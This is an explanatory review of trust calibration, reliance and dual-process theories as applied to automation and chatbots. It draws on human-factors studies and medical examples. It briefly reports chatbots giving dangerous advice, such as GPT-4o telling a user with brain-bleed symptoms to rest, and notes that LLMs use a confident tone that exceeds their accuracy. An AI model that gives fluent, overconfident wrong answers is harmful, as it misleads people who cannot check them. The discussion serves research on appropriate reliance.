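# Trust calibration and dual-process models in generative AI interfaces

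## What do trust, reliance and calibration mean here?

Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a machine and how well the machine performs. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, developed the idea for autopilots, control rooms and factory controllers. They have since applied it to chatbots, often together with dual-process theories from psychology, which separate quick, effortless judgment from slow, effortful reasoning. Both are relevant to when people check a machine's output and when they should.

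Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report a medical example of the problem in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios and asked what care they would seek, and most of the participants could consult a chatbot. In one scenario, the participant is a 20-year-old student who gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill. Two participants described the symptoms to OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o in nearly the same words, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room. It correctly told the other, who had also mentioned that the pain came on suddenly, to seek emergency care.

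Each of them then had to accept the answer, check it or reject it. They might check it by searching, calling a nurse or asking the chatbot another question, all of which take time and some idea of what to look for. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, point out that people looking for health information often know too little medicine to verify an answer. They may only be able to decide beforehand whether to ask a chatbot the question.

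GPT-4o is a large language model (LLM). Developers train an LLM on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, then train it further to produce answers that people or automatic graders score highly. The model generates a reply piece by piece, each a likely continuation of the text before it. The reply can be fluent whether or not the facts are right, because a false sentence can be as well formed and as typical of its kind as a true one. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) attributes the tendency to produce plausible falsehoods to this way of generating text. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) also lists poor reasoning and common human misconceptions as causes of error, and notes that a model that retrieves no documents leaves the user with no source to check.

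Different models make different errors. One man read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months, and spent three weeks in hospital with hallucinations and paranoia. In October 2026, Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots (*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, 2026). None repeated the mistake, but the answers left out information, and an omission is arguably harder for a layperson to spot than a false statement.

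Fluency matters because readers do not weigh every sentence. Psychologists call fast, low-effort, intuitive processing System 1 and slow, effortful, deliberate processing System 2. Someone who reads "lie down in a dark room" and accepts it because it sounds right is relying on System 1. Stopping to ask what else a stiff neck could mean requires System 2. Psychologists dispute whether the mind divides this way, but the labels are convenient for describing who checks and when.

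### Trust, reliance and capability

The standard definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004): a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The student with the headache meets both conditions, because they cannot be sure of the answer and could die of a wrong one. Someone who asks a chatbot for a limerick has nothing to lose, so trust hardly matters.

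Reliance means using or following a system's output. Lee and See distinguish this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude, using a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and a person's confidence in their own skill can all affect whether trust leads to reliance. Operators may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to engage it or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. A nurse who thinks highly of a chatbot's knowledge of drug interactions may still decide from memory because the patient is waiting and typing out the case would take three minutes.

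People can also rely on a system without trusting it much. Suppose a tenant doubts a chatbot's reading of her lease, but a lawyer would cost more than the deposit in dispute, so she sends the letter the chatbot drafted. Shoshana Zuboff found something similar in the paper mills she studied for her 1988 book on computers at work. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, computerization left some mill workers dependent on a machine they did not trust.

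For this reason, usage figures are poor evidence about trust. KFF's US poll, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), found that 32% of adults had consulted a chatbot about health in the past year. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* reports that about 42% of those who used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a professional. Some of that 42% presumably trusted the answer. Others may have been short of time, like an assistant principal interviewed by PBS who sometimes works 70 hours a week and does not necessarily have time for something she feels is minor. The percentage also does not show whether the answers were right.

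Changing people's trust in a system does not by itself help them decide when to rely on it. In an experiment with 500 participants, Zhou and colleagues found that structured messages about the risks of LLMs lowered trust in LLMs for health information, compared with a standard disclaimer. The messages did not make people more confident about when to rely on an LLM. Both results are self-reports, so they show that trust can change without a gain in that confidence, but they do not show whether people's behaviour changed.

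Capability means how well the system actually performs the particular task at hand. When Bean and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full text of their medical scenarios, it named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time. In conversations with participants, who often left out symptoms, it mentioned one only 65.7% of the time. Across the three models tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+), participants with a chatbot put a relevant condition in their final answer in fewer than 34.5% of cases. In several comparisons, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. These models date from 2024, and current ones would very likely do better alone. The gap between a model alone and a model with a user is the more durable finding. Someone who trusts a chatbot because it passes medical exams is therefore relying on its performance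 at a different task.

### Misuse and disuse

Long before chatbots, Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), named two ways in which people go wrong with machines. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which shows up as failures of monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of it. (They also describe abuse, where designers and managers automate a job without regard for what that does to the people left running it.)

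False alarms, they argue, are a common cause of disuse, and it is easy to underestimate how many a detector will produce. Imagine a detector that tests a boiler 10,000 times a month, with a real fault present in 10 of those tests. It catches all 10 faults and sounds falsely on just 2% of the other tests. That is still about 200 false alarms, or 20 for every real one. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm will be right for 95% of alarms but will miss every fault. Designers who set the sensitivity without considering how rare faults are in effect teach operators to ignore the alarm.

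Lee and See's best-known example of misuse is the *Royal Majesty*, a cruise ship that ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, on June 10, 1995, on its way from Bermuda to Boston. They write that the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. The accident investigation, NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), gives a longer time: the crew failed to detect the error for more than 34 hours, nearly the whole voyage. (The NTSB is the US National Transportation Safety Board.)

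Less than an hour after the ship left port, the antenna cable of its GPS receiver separated at the connection. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without allowing for wind or current. It signalled the change with a one-second series of chirps and the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a display about three inches high. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the switch and kept steering by the estimate. An alarm for bad position data compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Because both devices were now calculating the same estimate from the same inputs, their positions matched and the alarm did not sound.

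The officers plotted the ship's position every hour from the GPS. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the true position at the site of the grounding. Two officers testified that they had compared the systems from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them. The chief officer picked up a buoy on radar and took it for the one at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but it was probably another buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master he had because, as he later explained, he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He took no action when lookouts reported red lights, and then blue and white water dead ahead. The ship, with 1,509 people aboard, struck a shoal about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue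 came to about $7 million.

The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first in its statement of probable cause, followed by poor training and a deficient design. The design seems to deserve a good share of the blame, since the position on the screen looked as precise after the failure as before it. But the officers had better evidence, some of it visible from the bridge, and they trusted the screen instead.

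Lee and See illustrate disuse with Zuboff's paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. Part of the problem was that operators who had once judged the pulp at first hand now had to work from symbols. *I wouldn't bank on IT*, a review of Zuboff's book, describes a "crisis of trust" over what the symbols on the screen meant and what pressing a button actually did. Some workers in the mills instead came to rely on the computer so completely that, according to The Christian Science Monitor, they could not recognize a real problem on the floor unless it showed up on their screens.

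Chatbot researchers mostly write about overreliance, which means following wrong output, and underreliance, which means rejecting correct output. They judge both answer by answer, whereas the mill operators rejected a whole machine. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. *The Decision to Verify* describes underreliance as understudied and potentially just as harmful as overreliance.

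The same people can both underrely and overrely on a model in one sitting. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians whose own answer was wrong adopted correct advice from an LLM 64.3% of the time. Physicians whose own answer was right resisted incorrect advice 64.6% of the time, though this second figure is uncertain (95% interval 51% to 78%). Underreliance and overreliance therefore each occurred in a little over a third of the cases where they could. Urging these physicians to trust the LLM more or less would probably reduce one error and increase the other.

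### Two things called calibration

Lee and See use "calibration" to mean how closely a person's trust matches the system's capability. They call trust that exceeds capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also describe resolution and specificity as properties of well-placed trust, but these belong with the human-factors models. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, describe calibration as a match between perceived and actual trustworthiness. Their survey excludes studies that measured whether trust rose or fell without comparing it to what the system could do. That seems right to me by definition, because more trust is better calibrated only if there was too little before.

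That follows from the definition: a rise in trust improves calibration only where trust was too low before.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 tax questions and gets 70 right. A user who expects 90 right answers overtrusts it, one who expects 50 distrusts it, and one who expects 70 has calibrated trust. (This is a simplification, since trust is an attitude rather than a percentage.) But the calibrated user may still not know which 30 answers are wrong. If she rejects 30 at random, on average she will reject 21 right answers and 9 wrong ones, and follow the other 21 wrong ones. To do better, she needs discrimination, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

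In machine learning, calibration is how closely the confidence a model assigns to its answers matches how often they are correct. It is a property of the model and doesn't depend on a user. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and 90 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 70 are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A weak model can also be well calibrated, for example if it assigns 40% confidence to its answers and is right 40% of the time.

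Neither kind of calibration guarantees the other. A model may state 90% confidence and be right 70% of the time, while a user who has seen enough of its errors expects 70% and so trusts it about the right amount. Another model may correctly state 70%, but a user who skims past the number and reads the assured prose may expect 95%. Many chatbot answers include no number, so users must judge by tone, and Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that the confident tone of LLMs does not always match their accuracy. In the study by Bean and colleagues, one participant who was asked to justify a choice said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another withheld some symptoms from the chatbot and later used them to check the conditions it had suggested.

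## How do human-factors models explain trust in machines?

Human-factors models of trust began with the idea that people come to trust a machine roughly as they come to trust each other. Bonnie Muir developed this idea in papers published in 1987 and 1994, which *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) describes in detail. Muir took half of her model from the sociologist Bernard Barber, who had defined trust as the expectation that the natural and moral order will persist, that people will do their jobs competently, and that they will put others' interests first when duty requires it. She took the other half from John Rempel and colleagues' work on close relationships. In their account, a person first finds a partner's behaviour predictable, then comes to see the partner as dependable, and finally has faith that the partner will be caring in situations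 the two have not faced before. Muir expected trust in a machine to develop in the same order.

### The pasteurisation plant

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, tested the model on people running a simulated milk plant. Raw milk flows from a vat through a heater to a three-way valve. Milk between 70 and 85°C goes on to the output vat, hotter milk burns and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the first vat. The operator tries to produce as much pasteurised milk as possible, and can either set the pump by typing commands or leave it to an automatic controller. The plant suits experiments on trust because researchers can choose when the pump fails and see whether the operator takes over.

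Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. Operators used the automation they trusted and did the rest by hand. The more they trusted the automation, the less they monitored it.

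Trust did not develop in the order Muir expected. Faith was the best predictor of overall trust at first, followed by dependability and then predictability. Lee and See suggest this happened because the operators had read a description of what the automation was for, so they could trust its purpose before they had seen it do anything. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) followed the original procedure in *Revisiting human-machine trust* but found that dependability predicted trust best. Jieun Lee reports the same result from 12 male students, and again from a group of engineering students. These groups are too small to settle which stage comes first. Perhaps, as Lee and See argue, there are no fixed stages, and people base their trust on whatever information they have.

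### Trust from one trial to the next

Moray also used the plant with John Lee (of Lee and See) to follow trust over time. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes their 1992 experiment. Operators ran two pumps and a heater for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. The researchers introduced pump faults on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

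Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings, which Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, write out as follows:

Trust(t) = φ₁ Trust(t−1) + A₁ Performance(t) + A₁φ₂ Performance(t−1) + A₂ Fault(t) + A₂φ₃ Fault(t−1) + a(t)

Trust(t) is the operator's trust after trial t, Performance is the plant's output, Fault records whether the pump failed, and a(t) is random variation. φ₁ sets how much of the previous trial's trust carries over. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults, and the terms marked t−1 account for the continuing effects of the previous trial's output and faults.

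Suppose, for illustration, that φ₁ is 0.6 and a fault immediately lowers trust by 2 points, and ignore the other delayed terms. One trial later, trust is still 1.2 points below where it would have been, then 0.72, then 0.43. Lee and See describe this pattern as inertia. Because of it, even an attentive operator's trust will be badly calibrated for a while after any change. If the pump breaks for good, her trust takes several trials to fall far enough, and if an engineer repairs it, her trust stays too low for several more.

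The equation fits brief faults better than lasting ones. When a fault persisted, trust fell, then began to recover once operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. The equation's fixed coefficients can't represent this learning. Lee and See also report that a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant error, presumably because an operator can correct for a pump that always runs 10% slow.

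In further experiments, published in 1994, Lee and Moray found that operators' choice between automatic and manual control depended on both their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual skill. They tended to use automatic control when trust exceeded self-confidence, and manual control when the reverse was true. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee's 1992 dissertation behind this work, reports that a time-series model based on trust and self-confidence accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the plant's three automatic controllers. That is a close fit for human behaviour, but part of it comes from a separate bias that the model included for each operator.

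Both sides of the comparison are beliefs, and either can be wrong. Lee and See cite an experiment in which the automation copied the participants' behaviour and performed exactly as well, yet the participants had more confidence in themselves. At the plant, this kind of error could have serious consequences. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) report that when disturbances made the plant hard to run by hand, very few operators switched to automatic control. The others carried on manually even when it led to a catastrophic failure. When faults disabled the automatic controllers instead, operators did switch to manual.

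Trust and self-confidence may also be less separate than the comparison implies. Lee and Moray's ratings suggested that they were independent. But a driver who knows the streets can see when she would have done better without a navigation aid. Lee and See describe a study in which such an aid's errors reduced trust more among drivers in a familiar city, where they were more confident, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

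### Lee and See's model

In 2004 Lee and See combined these experiments with research on trust between people. In their model, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and intention leads to reliance, with different factors affecting each step. For example, a lorry driver with a new navigation app bases her beliefs about it on a few trips, the look of the screen and what other drivers say. How much those beliefs lead her to trust the app depends partly on how readily she trusts in general. Whether she then intends to follow it today also depends on how busy she is, how serious a delay would be and how well she thinks she knows the roads. Even if she intends to use it, she may not have time to type in the address.

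Hearsay can have a strong influence at the first link. People respond more slowly to a warning system that gives false alarms, but in one experiment cited by Lee and See, gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this slowing. The gossip apparently influenced participants more than their own experience of the alarms did.

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into three kinds, which Lee and Moray introduced in 1992. Performance is what the machine does, as when a navigation app gets a lorry driver to 20 deliveries in a row on time. Process is how the machine works, for example by collecting speeds from other drivers' phones. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the current use falls within what they intended. The lorry driver could have excellent evidence about performance and process and still be wrong to rely on the app, because its designers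 had cars in mind and the fastest route may go under a low bridge. According to Lee and See, trust based on several of these kinds of information is more robust than trust based on only one, though they draw mainly on studies of trust between people.

They recommend that designers show users a machine's past performance, purpose and intermediate results, and aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. They also suggest that a simple algorithm people understand may sometimes serve them better than a more capable one they misjudge, because the result depends on the person and the machine together. They present this as a research question rather than a finding.

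#### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust can be well calibrated on average and still be far off for particular tasks. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 95% of questions about what a drug is for, 75% of questions about side effects and 55% of questions about doses. Someone who asks about each equally often and expects 75% accuracy on all three is right on average, but she trusts the chatbot too much on doses and too little on what drugs are for.

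Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose a system's success rate is 40 percentage points higher on the best of its three functions than on the worst. A user who expects the same success rate from all three has no resolution. "Functional specificity" means that a person's trust attaches to particular functions and not to the whole system. If the user instead expected 77%, 75% and 73%, she would have some specificity because she would judge each function separately. Her resolution would still be poor, because a 40-point difference in capability would produce only a 4-point difference in trust.

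Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability over time. A lack of it contributed to the grounding of the *Royal Majesty*. The officers' trust in the GPS was reasonable when the ship left Bermuda, but it didn't change after the antenna cable came loose.

In the milk plant, distrust of one pump did not spread to independent equipment, which is some evidence that people's trust can be functionally specific. Dekarske and colleagues found signs that trust in one machine can still affect trust in another. They had 80 people search a hidden grid for odd-looking circles alongside a blue, an orange or a yellow automated searcher. Each searcher reported a fixed share (20%, 50% or 100%) of the circles it found. When the searcher's capability changed from trial to trial, a model that included changes over time predicted trust better than one based only on the current searcher's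 features. People's trust in the orange searcher may therefore have depended partly on how well the blue one had just done. The searchers looked alike apart from their colour, which probably made them easy to confuse.

#### Reasoning, resemblance and feeling

Lee and See describe three processes by which people turn information into trust. The analytic process is reasoning from evidence, as when an operator works out how often a pump has failed and what a failure would cost. The analogical process relies on categories, rules and reputation, as when an operator concludes that a controller is probably sound because it comes from a good manufacturer. The affective process is an emotional response when a machine confirms or violates an expectation. One of Zuboff's mill workers lost information when he was away from the sound and smell of the boiler and the colour of its fire, but he also told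 her that being away from them made him uncomfortable.

In Lee and See's model, feeling affects reasoning more than the reverse, and trust is ultimately an affective response. The contrast between feeling and reasoning resembles the one between System 1 and System 2, though the model has three processes. Much of the evidence Lee and See cite comes from neurology. Before healthy participants in a gambling task could say which choices were risky, they had begun to avoid them and showed a stress response in the skin when about to make one. Patients with damage to a region at the front of the brain could still reason but did much worse at the task.

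These experiments show that emotion can guide choice under uncertainty, but they didn't test trust in machines, so the claim that affect dominates trust in automation is an extrapolation. Lee and See cite more direct evidence from studies of websites, where features with no obvious connection to accuracy changed how much readers trusted the content. Readers trusted an article more when it had a formal photograph of the author and less when the photograph was informal. This shows that appearance affects trust, but not that feelings outweigh reasons when people have good ones.

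#### The loop

Reliance also produces new information, which changes beliefs, so the chain becomes a loop. An operator who distrusts an automatic pump runs it by hand. She then never sees the automatic controller at work, so she can't find out that it has improved. Lee and See offer this as one explanation for why trust in the plant's automation did not fully recover when the automation became reliable again.

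Small differences at the start can therefore grow. Two operators might both rate their own skill at 5 out of 10, but one rates her trust in the controller at 5.1 and the other at 4.9. By the self-confidence rule, the first switches it on, watches it work and trusts it more, while the second keeps manual control and learns nothing about it. After a week, their trust ratings could be far apart. Lee and See think a process like this may explain the large differences between individuals in these experiments.

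The loop between trust and reliance is weaker when people can observe a machine without relying on it. For example, a pilot can see a display mark possible targets incorrectly without acting on it, but an operator can see how well an automatic pump works only by using it.

### Counting successes and failures

A simple way to decide how much trust should change with evidence is to count successes and failures. Suppose someone starts with a mildly favourable view of a machine, as if she had already seen it succeed twice and fail once. Statisticians write this as Beta(2,1), a probability distribution over the machine's unknown success rate, with a mean of 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or 67%. She then sees eight successes and two failures. Adding them to the starting counts gives Beta(10,3), with a mean of 10 ÷ 13, so she now expects the machine to succeed 77% of the time. Another ten trials with the same results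 would raise this only to 78%, because each new trial changes the estimate less as the record grows.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turn this into a model of what people actually do by giving successes and failures different weights. Each success adds wˢ to the first count and each failure adds wᶠ to the second. Predicted trust after any trial is the first count divided by the sum of the two. If the person in the example gives a failure twice the weight of a success, eight successes and two failures take her from Beta(2,1) to Beta(10,5), and her trust is back at 0.67. More experience will not help her. With a success rate of r, trust in this model eventually settles at

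r wˢ ÷ (r wˢ + (1 − r) wᶠ)

which for a machine that succeeds 80% of the time is again 0.67. Read as an expected success rate, that is permanent distrust, and it persists however long she watches.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that people give an automated aid's failures more weight than its successes. In the experiment, 75 participants took a memory test with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. On each of 40 trials, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received the aid's advice, made a final choice and rated their trust from 0 to 100. When a participant's first and final choices were both wrong, good advice raised trust by 1.6 points on average and bad advice lowered it by 4.2. When both choices were right, good advice raised trust by 1.2 points and bad advice lowered it by 3.7.

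Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that failures affect trust more than successes do. Failures do have a larger effect, but someone who only kept count of successes and failures would show much the same pattern. If that person expects a 70% success rate, a failure differs from the expectation by 0.7 and a success by 0.3, so a failure shifts the expectation 2.3 times as far. The ratios in the experiment were about 2.6 and 3.1, so ordinary learning could explain a good part of the asymmetry. Guo and Yang's model separates this learning from any extra weight people give to failures, because it accounts for how surprising each outcome was before it estimates the weights. They fitted it to ratings from 39 people who worked with simulated drones, and failures did carry more weight for most of them. Some extra sensitivity to failure is therefore probably real, but raw drops in trust exaggerate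 it.

Guo and Yang's model predicted trust with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's equation. The comparison is not entirely fair, since Guo and Yang modified the older equation to use only the drones' record of success and failure. But they also point out that the equation's effects are linear, so the hundredth failure lowers trust as much as the first, and its predictions can fall outside the scale.

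Even with separate weights, counting leaves out the order of events, people's feelings and the consequences of an error. Lee and See report that early unreliability continues to depress trust after a machine improves. When participants in the memory test had first chosen correctly, equally bad advice lowered their trust in the aid by 5.0 points if they ended up with the wrong answer but only 3.7 if they kept the right one. Guo and Yang also assume that a machine's ability stays constant and that people learn at once whether it succeeded. Those assumptions hold for a memory test with feedback, but much less so for someone who asks a chatbot about her lease and may never find out whether the answer was right.

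### What people bring to a machine

A counting model needs a starting point, and Beta(2,1) was arbitrary. Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir proposed a scheme in 2015 that helps to show where starting points come from. According to Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, they reviewed 101 papers containing 127 studies. Jieun Lee's account of the scheme gives its three layers:

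| Layer | What shapes it | Example: a nurse and a new dosing program |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional trust | Culture, age, gender, personality | She tends to trust technology |
| Situational trust | Workload, perceived risk, self-confidence, mood | Tonight the ward is short of staff |
| Learned trust | Reputation and similar systems before use; the system's performance during use | The last program from this company was good, and this one has just made an error |

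Hoff and Bashir divide learned trust into an initial part, which a person has before using the system, and a dynamic part, which changes during use. Lee and See describe how trust changes, while Hoff and Bashir mostly classify what can make two people trust the same machine differently. The layers in Hoff and Bashir's scheme are not fully separate. Jieun Lee points out that a person's disposition may also affect how dependable a system seems during use, which would put the same influence in two layers.

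In the memory test, participants' general tendency to trust automation, which Yang and colleagues measured beforehand, mattered less than their experience with the aid. After 40 trials, each extra point on that 100-point measure was associated with 0.45 more points of trust in the aid, and each extra percentage point of reliability with 1.32 more. The difference between a 70% and a 90% reliable aid therefore corresponded to about 26 points of trust, and a typical difference in disposition to perhaps 6. Half an hour with a machine that gives immediate feedback seems enough to outweigh most of people's initial disposition to trust it.

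Guo and Yang found that most of their 39 participants adjusted their trust to the drones' performance, after which their trust stabilized. Some participants, whom they call "oscillators", had trust that kept fluctuating. Four "disbelievers" reported very low trust almost throughout the experiment, however well the drones performed.

Lee and See cite a study that measured people's general tendency to trust automation with a questionnaire called a "complacency" scale. In one condition, high scorers detected 53.4% of automation failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7%. This single result suggests that a disposition to trust automation is different from a failure to pay attention to it.

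### Missing the rare failure

All these ways of learning require people to notice when a machine fails. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review that attention is central to whether they do. The review connected two problems that researchers had mostly studied separately. Complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, which leads people to miss its failures or catch them late. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It produces errors of omission, when people fail to act because the machine did not alert them, and errors of commission, when they follow bad advice. In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, both problems arise when people attend too little to the information that would expose the error. They may look away because other tasks compete for their attention, or look at the contrary evidence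 without taking it in.

The experiments behind this account used flight simulations in which participants steered, managed fuel and watched an automated system that monitored the engines. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in 1993 that people with several tasks were poor at detecting failures of highly reliable automation, and did worse when its reliability was constant than when it varied. In an earlier study, people whose only task was to monitor the automation caught almost every failure. The 1993 participants were inexperienced and the failures unrealistically common, so the researchers repeated the work with experienced pilots and then with infrequent failures. Lee and See report that the results were the same.

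The most reliable machines can be the hardest to supervise. An operator who sees a fault every few minutes has a reason to keep watching and gets practice at recognising faults. If the machine fails only once a month, the operator has neither that reason nor that practice, and other tasks need immediate attention. Parasuraman and Riley list the automation's consistency and reliability, and the operator's workload, among the factors that affect monitoring.

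Excessive trust may contribute to missed failures. Muir and Moray found that operators watched trusted automation less, and John Lee found that they watched untrusted automation more. An operator who looks less often also sees fewer failures, so the machine seems more reliable than it is and her trust can keep growing. But trust can't be the whole explanation, because the number of other tasks an operator has also makes a large difference. Two operators who trust an autopilot equally may differ in which failures they catch simply because one of them is also managing the fuel.

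Moray himself objected that missed failures do not prove complacency, because a sensible person checks only as often as the risk justifies. Suppose a check takes one minute, an undetected failure wastes 50 minutes, and failures occur once in 100 trials. Checking every trial would take 100 minutes and save only 50, so the operator should let the failure through. An experimenter who counts only missed failures would wrongly call her complacent. If failures occurred once in 20 trials, or each wasted ten times as long, she should check every time. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* still did badly by this standard, since comparing two position readings takes moments and the grounding cost millions of dollars.

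Given this objection, a researcher who wants to show that someone monitors too little must know what the person gives up by monitoring, as well as how many failures they missed. Few of these experiments specify this, so their detection rates are stronger evidence that reliable automation reduces monitoring than that people monitor irrationally.

In the simulator, returning the engine-monitoring task to participants for ten minutes substantially improved their detection of later failures. Manual practice also matters after an operator notices a failure. Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial process control, observed that operators usually have to take over when something is wrong. They then need unusual actions to control the process, and they may not be able to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own last adjustment. She concluded that an operator who takes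 over needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

### From calibration to responsivity

Most of this research treats the machine as having a fixed capability that a person has to estimate. Lee and See noticed that this differs from trust between people, where each side knows the other is forming an opinion and behaves accordingly. They cite an experiment in which participants could hand over a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another person, though the same program ran the pump in both cases. How trustworthy participants thought they themselves appeared affected their decisions to delegate to the supposed person, but not to the automation.

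In their 2023 review, *Trusting Automation: Designing for Responsivity and Resilience*, Erin Chiou and John Lee argued that the older approach, which Lee had helped to build, had become too narrow. Calibration research, they wrote, concentrates on whether one person relies appropriately on one machine. It neglects how people can influence the machine in return, and how well the larger system of people and machines cooperates and recovers from trouble. They propose that designers support trusting as a continuing process, rather than aim to maximise or calibrate trust. Designers would do this through responsivity, which means that the machine adjusts to people's goals and helps to resolve conflicts between them. Dekarske and colleagues cite the review when discussing systems that work with people for hours or longer and may have to negotiate goals and norms with them.

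A designer concerned with calibration would want the lorry driver to know how often her app's routes are the fastest. Chiou and Lee would also ask how the app responds when she tells it that she needs a road with no low bridges. It might change the route, explain that no such road exists or carry on as before. Knowing how reliably the app finds fast routes is of little use to her if her goal differs from the one the designers assumed.

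Sheridan had gone further in 2019, suggesting that automation could keep a record of its interactions with each user, model how far to trust that user and adapt its behaviour. It might suggest an easier display, or disable an option that the user seemed likely to misuse. He presented this as a concept, without data, and said researchers would still have to work out what such a system should record and how it should respond.

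Responsivity addresses a weakness in the older models, but it doesn't remove the need for calibration. An app can redraw the route at the driver's request and still have the height of a bridge wrong. A machine that adapts readily to its user may also adapt to her mistakes. The driver still has to decide whether to follow the new route, so she needs some idea of how likely it is to be right.

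## What do dual-process theories add?

Dual-process theories are about the moment when someone reads one answer and either accepts it or stops to check. Human-factors models explain less about this moment and mostly describe trust that builds up over many encounters with a machine.

The version most common in research on AI advice comes from Jonathan Evans, Keith Stanovich and Daniel Kahneman. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, call it "default-interventionist". An intuitive answer comes to mind quickly, and slower reflection may then intervene. In the usual account, people start to reflect when they notice a conflict or feel a doubt. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may keep her deposit, and it replies that he may, because she gave notice late. The reply seems right to her before she has tried to assess it. She will reread the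 lease only if something bothers her, such as a memory of posting her notice on time.

Evans and Stanovich define the two kinds of thinking by their use of working memory, the limited store in which people hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. Intuitive processes don't need it, and they run whether or not the person wants them to. Reflection needs it because a user has to keep a supposition ("what if the chatbot has the date wrong?") separate from what she currently believes. Slowness, conscious awareness and abstract reasoning often accompany reflection, but they are not part of the definition. Evans and Stanovich also prefer "Type 1" and "Type 2" to the older labels "System 1" and "System 2", which are still common, because "system" suggests two distinct places in the brain.

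In this theory, intuition can be right and deliberation can be wrong. An experienced pharmacist may see at a glance that a dose is ten times too high. Evans and Stanovich say that intuition does well in "benign" environments, where people have practised with useful cues that nobody exploits. It does badly in "hostile" ones, where good cues are missing or where others arrange them to their own advantage, as advertisers do. Reading chatbot answers seems closer to the hostile case. Assured, well-organised prose used to be some evidence that the writer knew the subject, but it is much weaker evidence when an LLM produces it. Training on people's ratings may also favour answers that raters find convincing at a glance.

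### The bat and the ball

*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the Cognitive Reflection Test, the best-known measure of whether people look past a first answer. In the first of its three short problems, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and test-takers must work out how much the ball costs.

Most people think of 10 cents. Kahneman and Frederick's explanation, which *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* quotes, is that $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents, and 10 cents is about the right size for the answer. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs b dollars, the bat costs b + 1.00, so

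b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10

which gives 2b = 0.10 and b = 0.05. The ball costs 5 cents.

Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, mostly American undergraduates. A third got every problem wrong and 17% got all three right. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, fewer than half got all three right. Some of these errors may be due to weak arithmetic, but Frederick has good evidence that the wrong answer usually comes to mind first. In the margins of the test papers, people often crossed out 10 cents and wrote 5 cents, but never the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents also thought the problem was easier. They guessed that 92% of people would solve it, while those who answered correctly guessed 62%.

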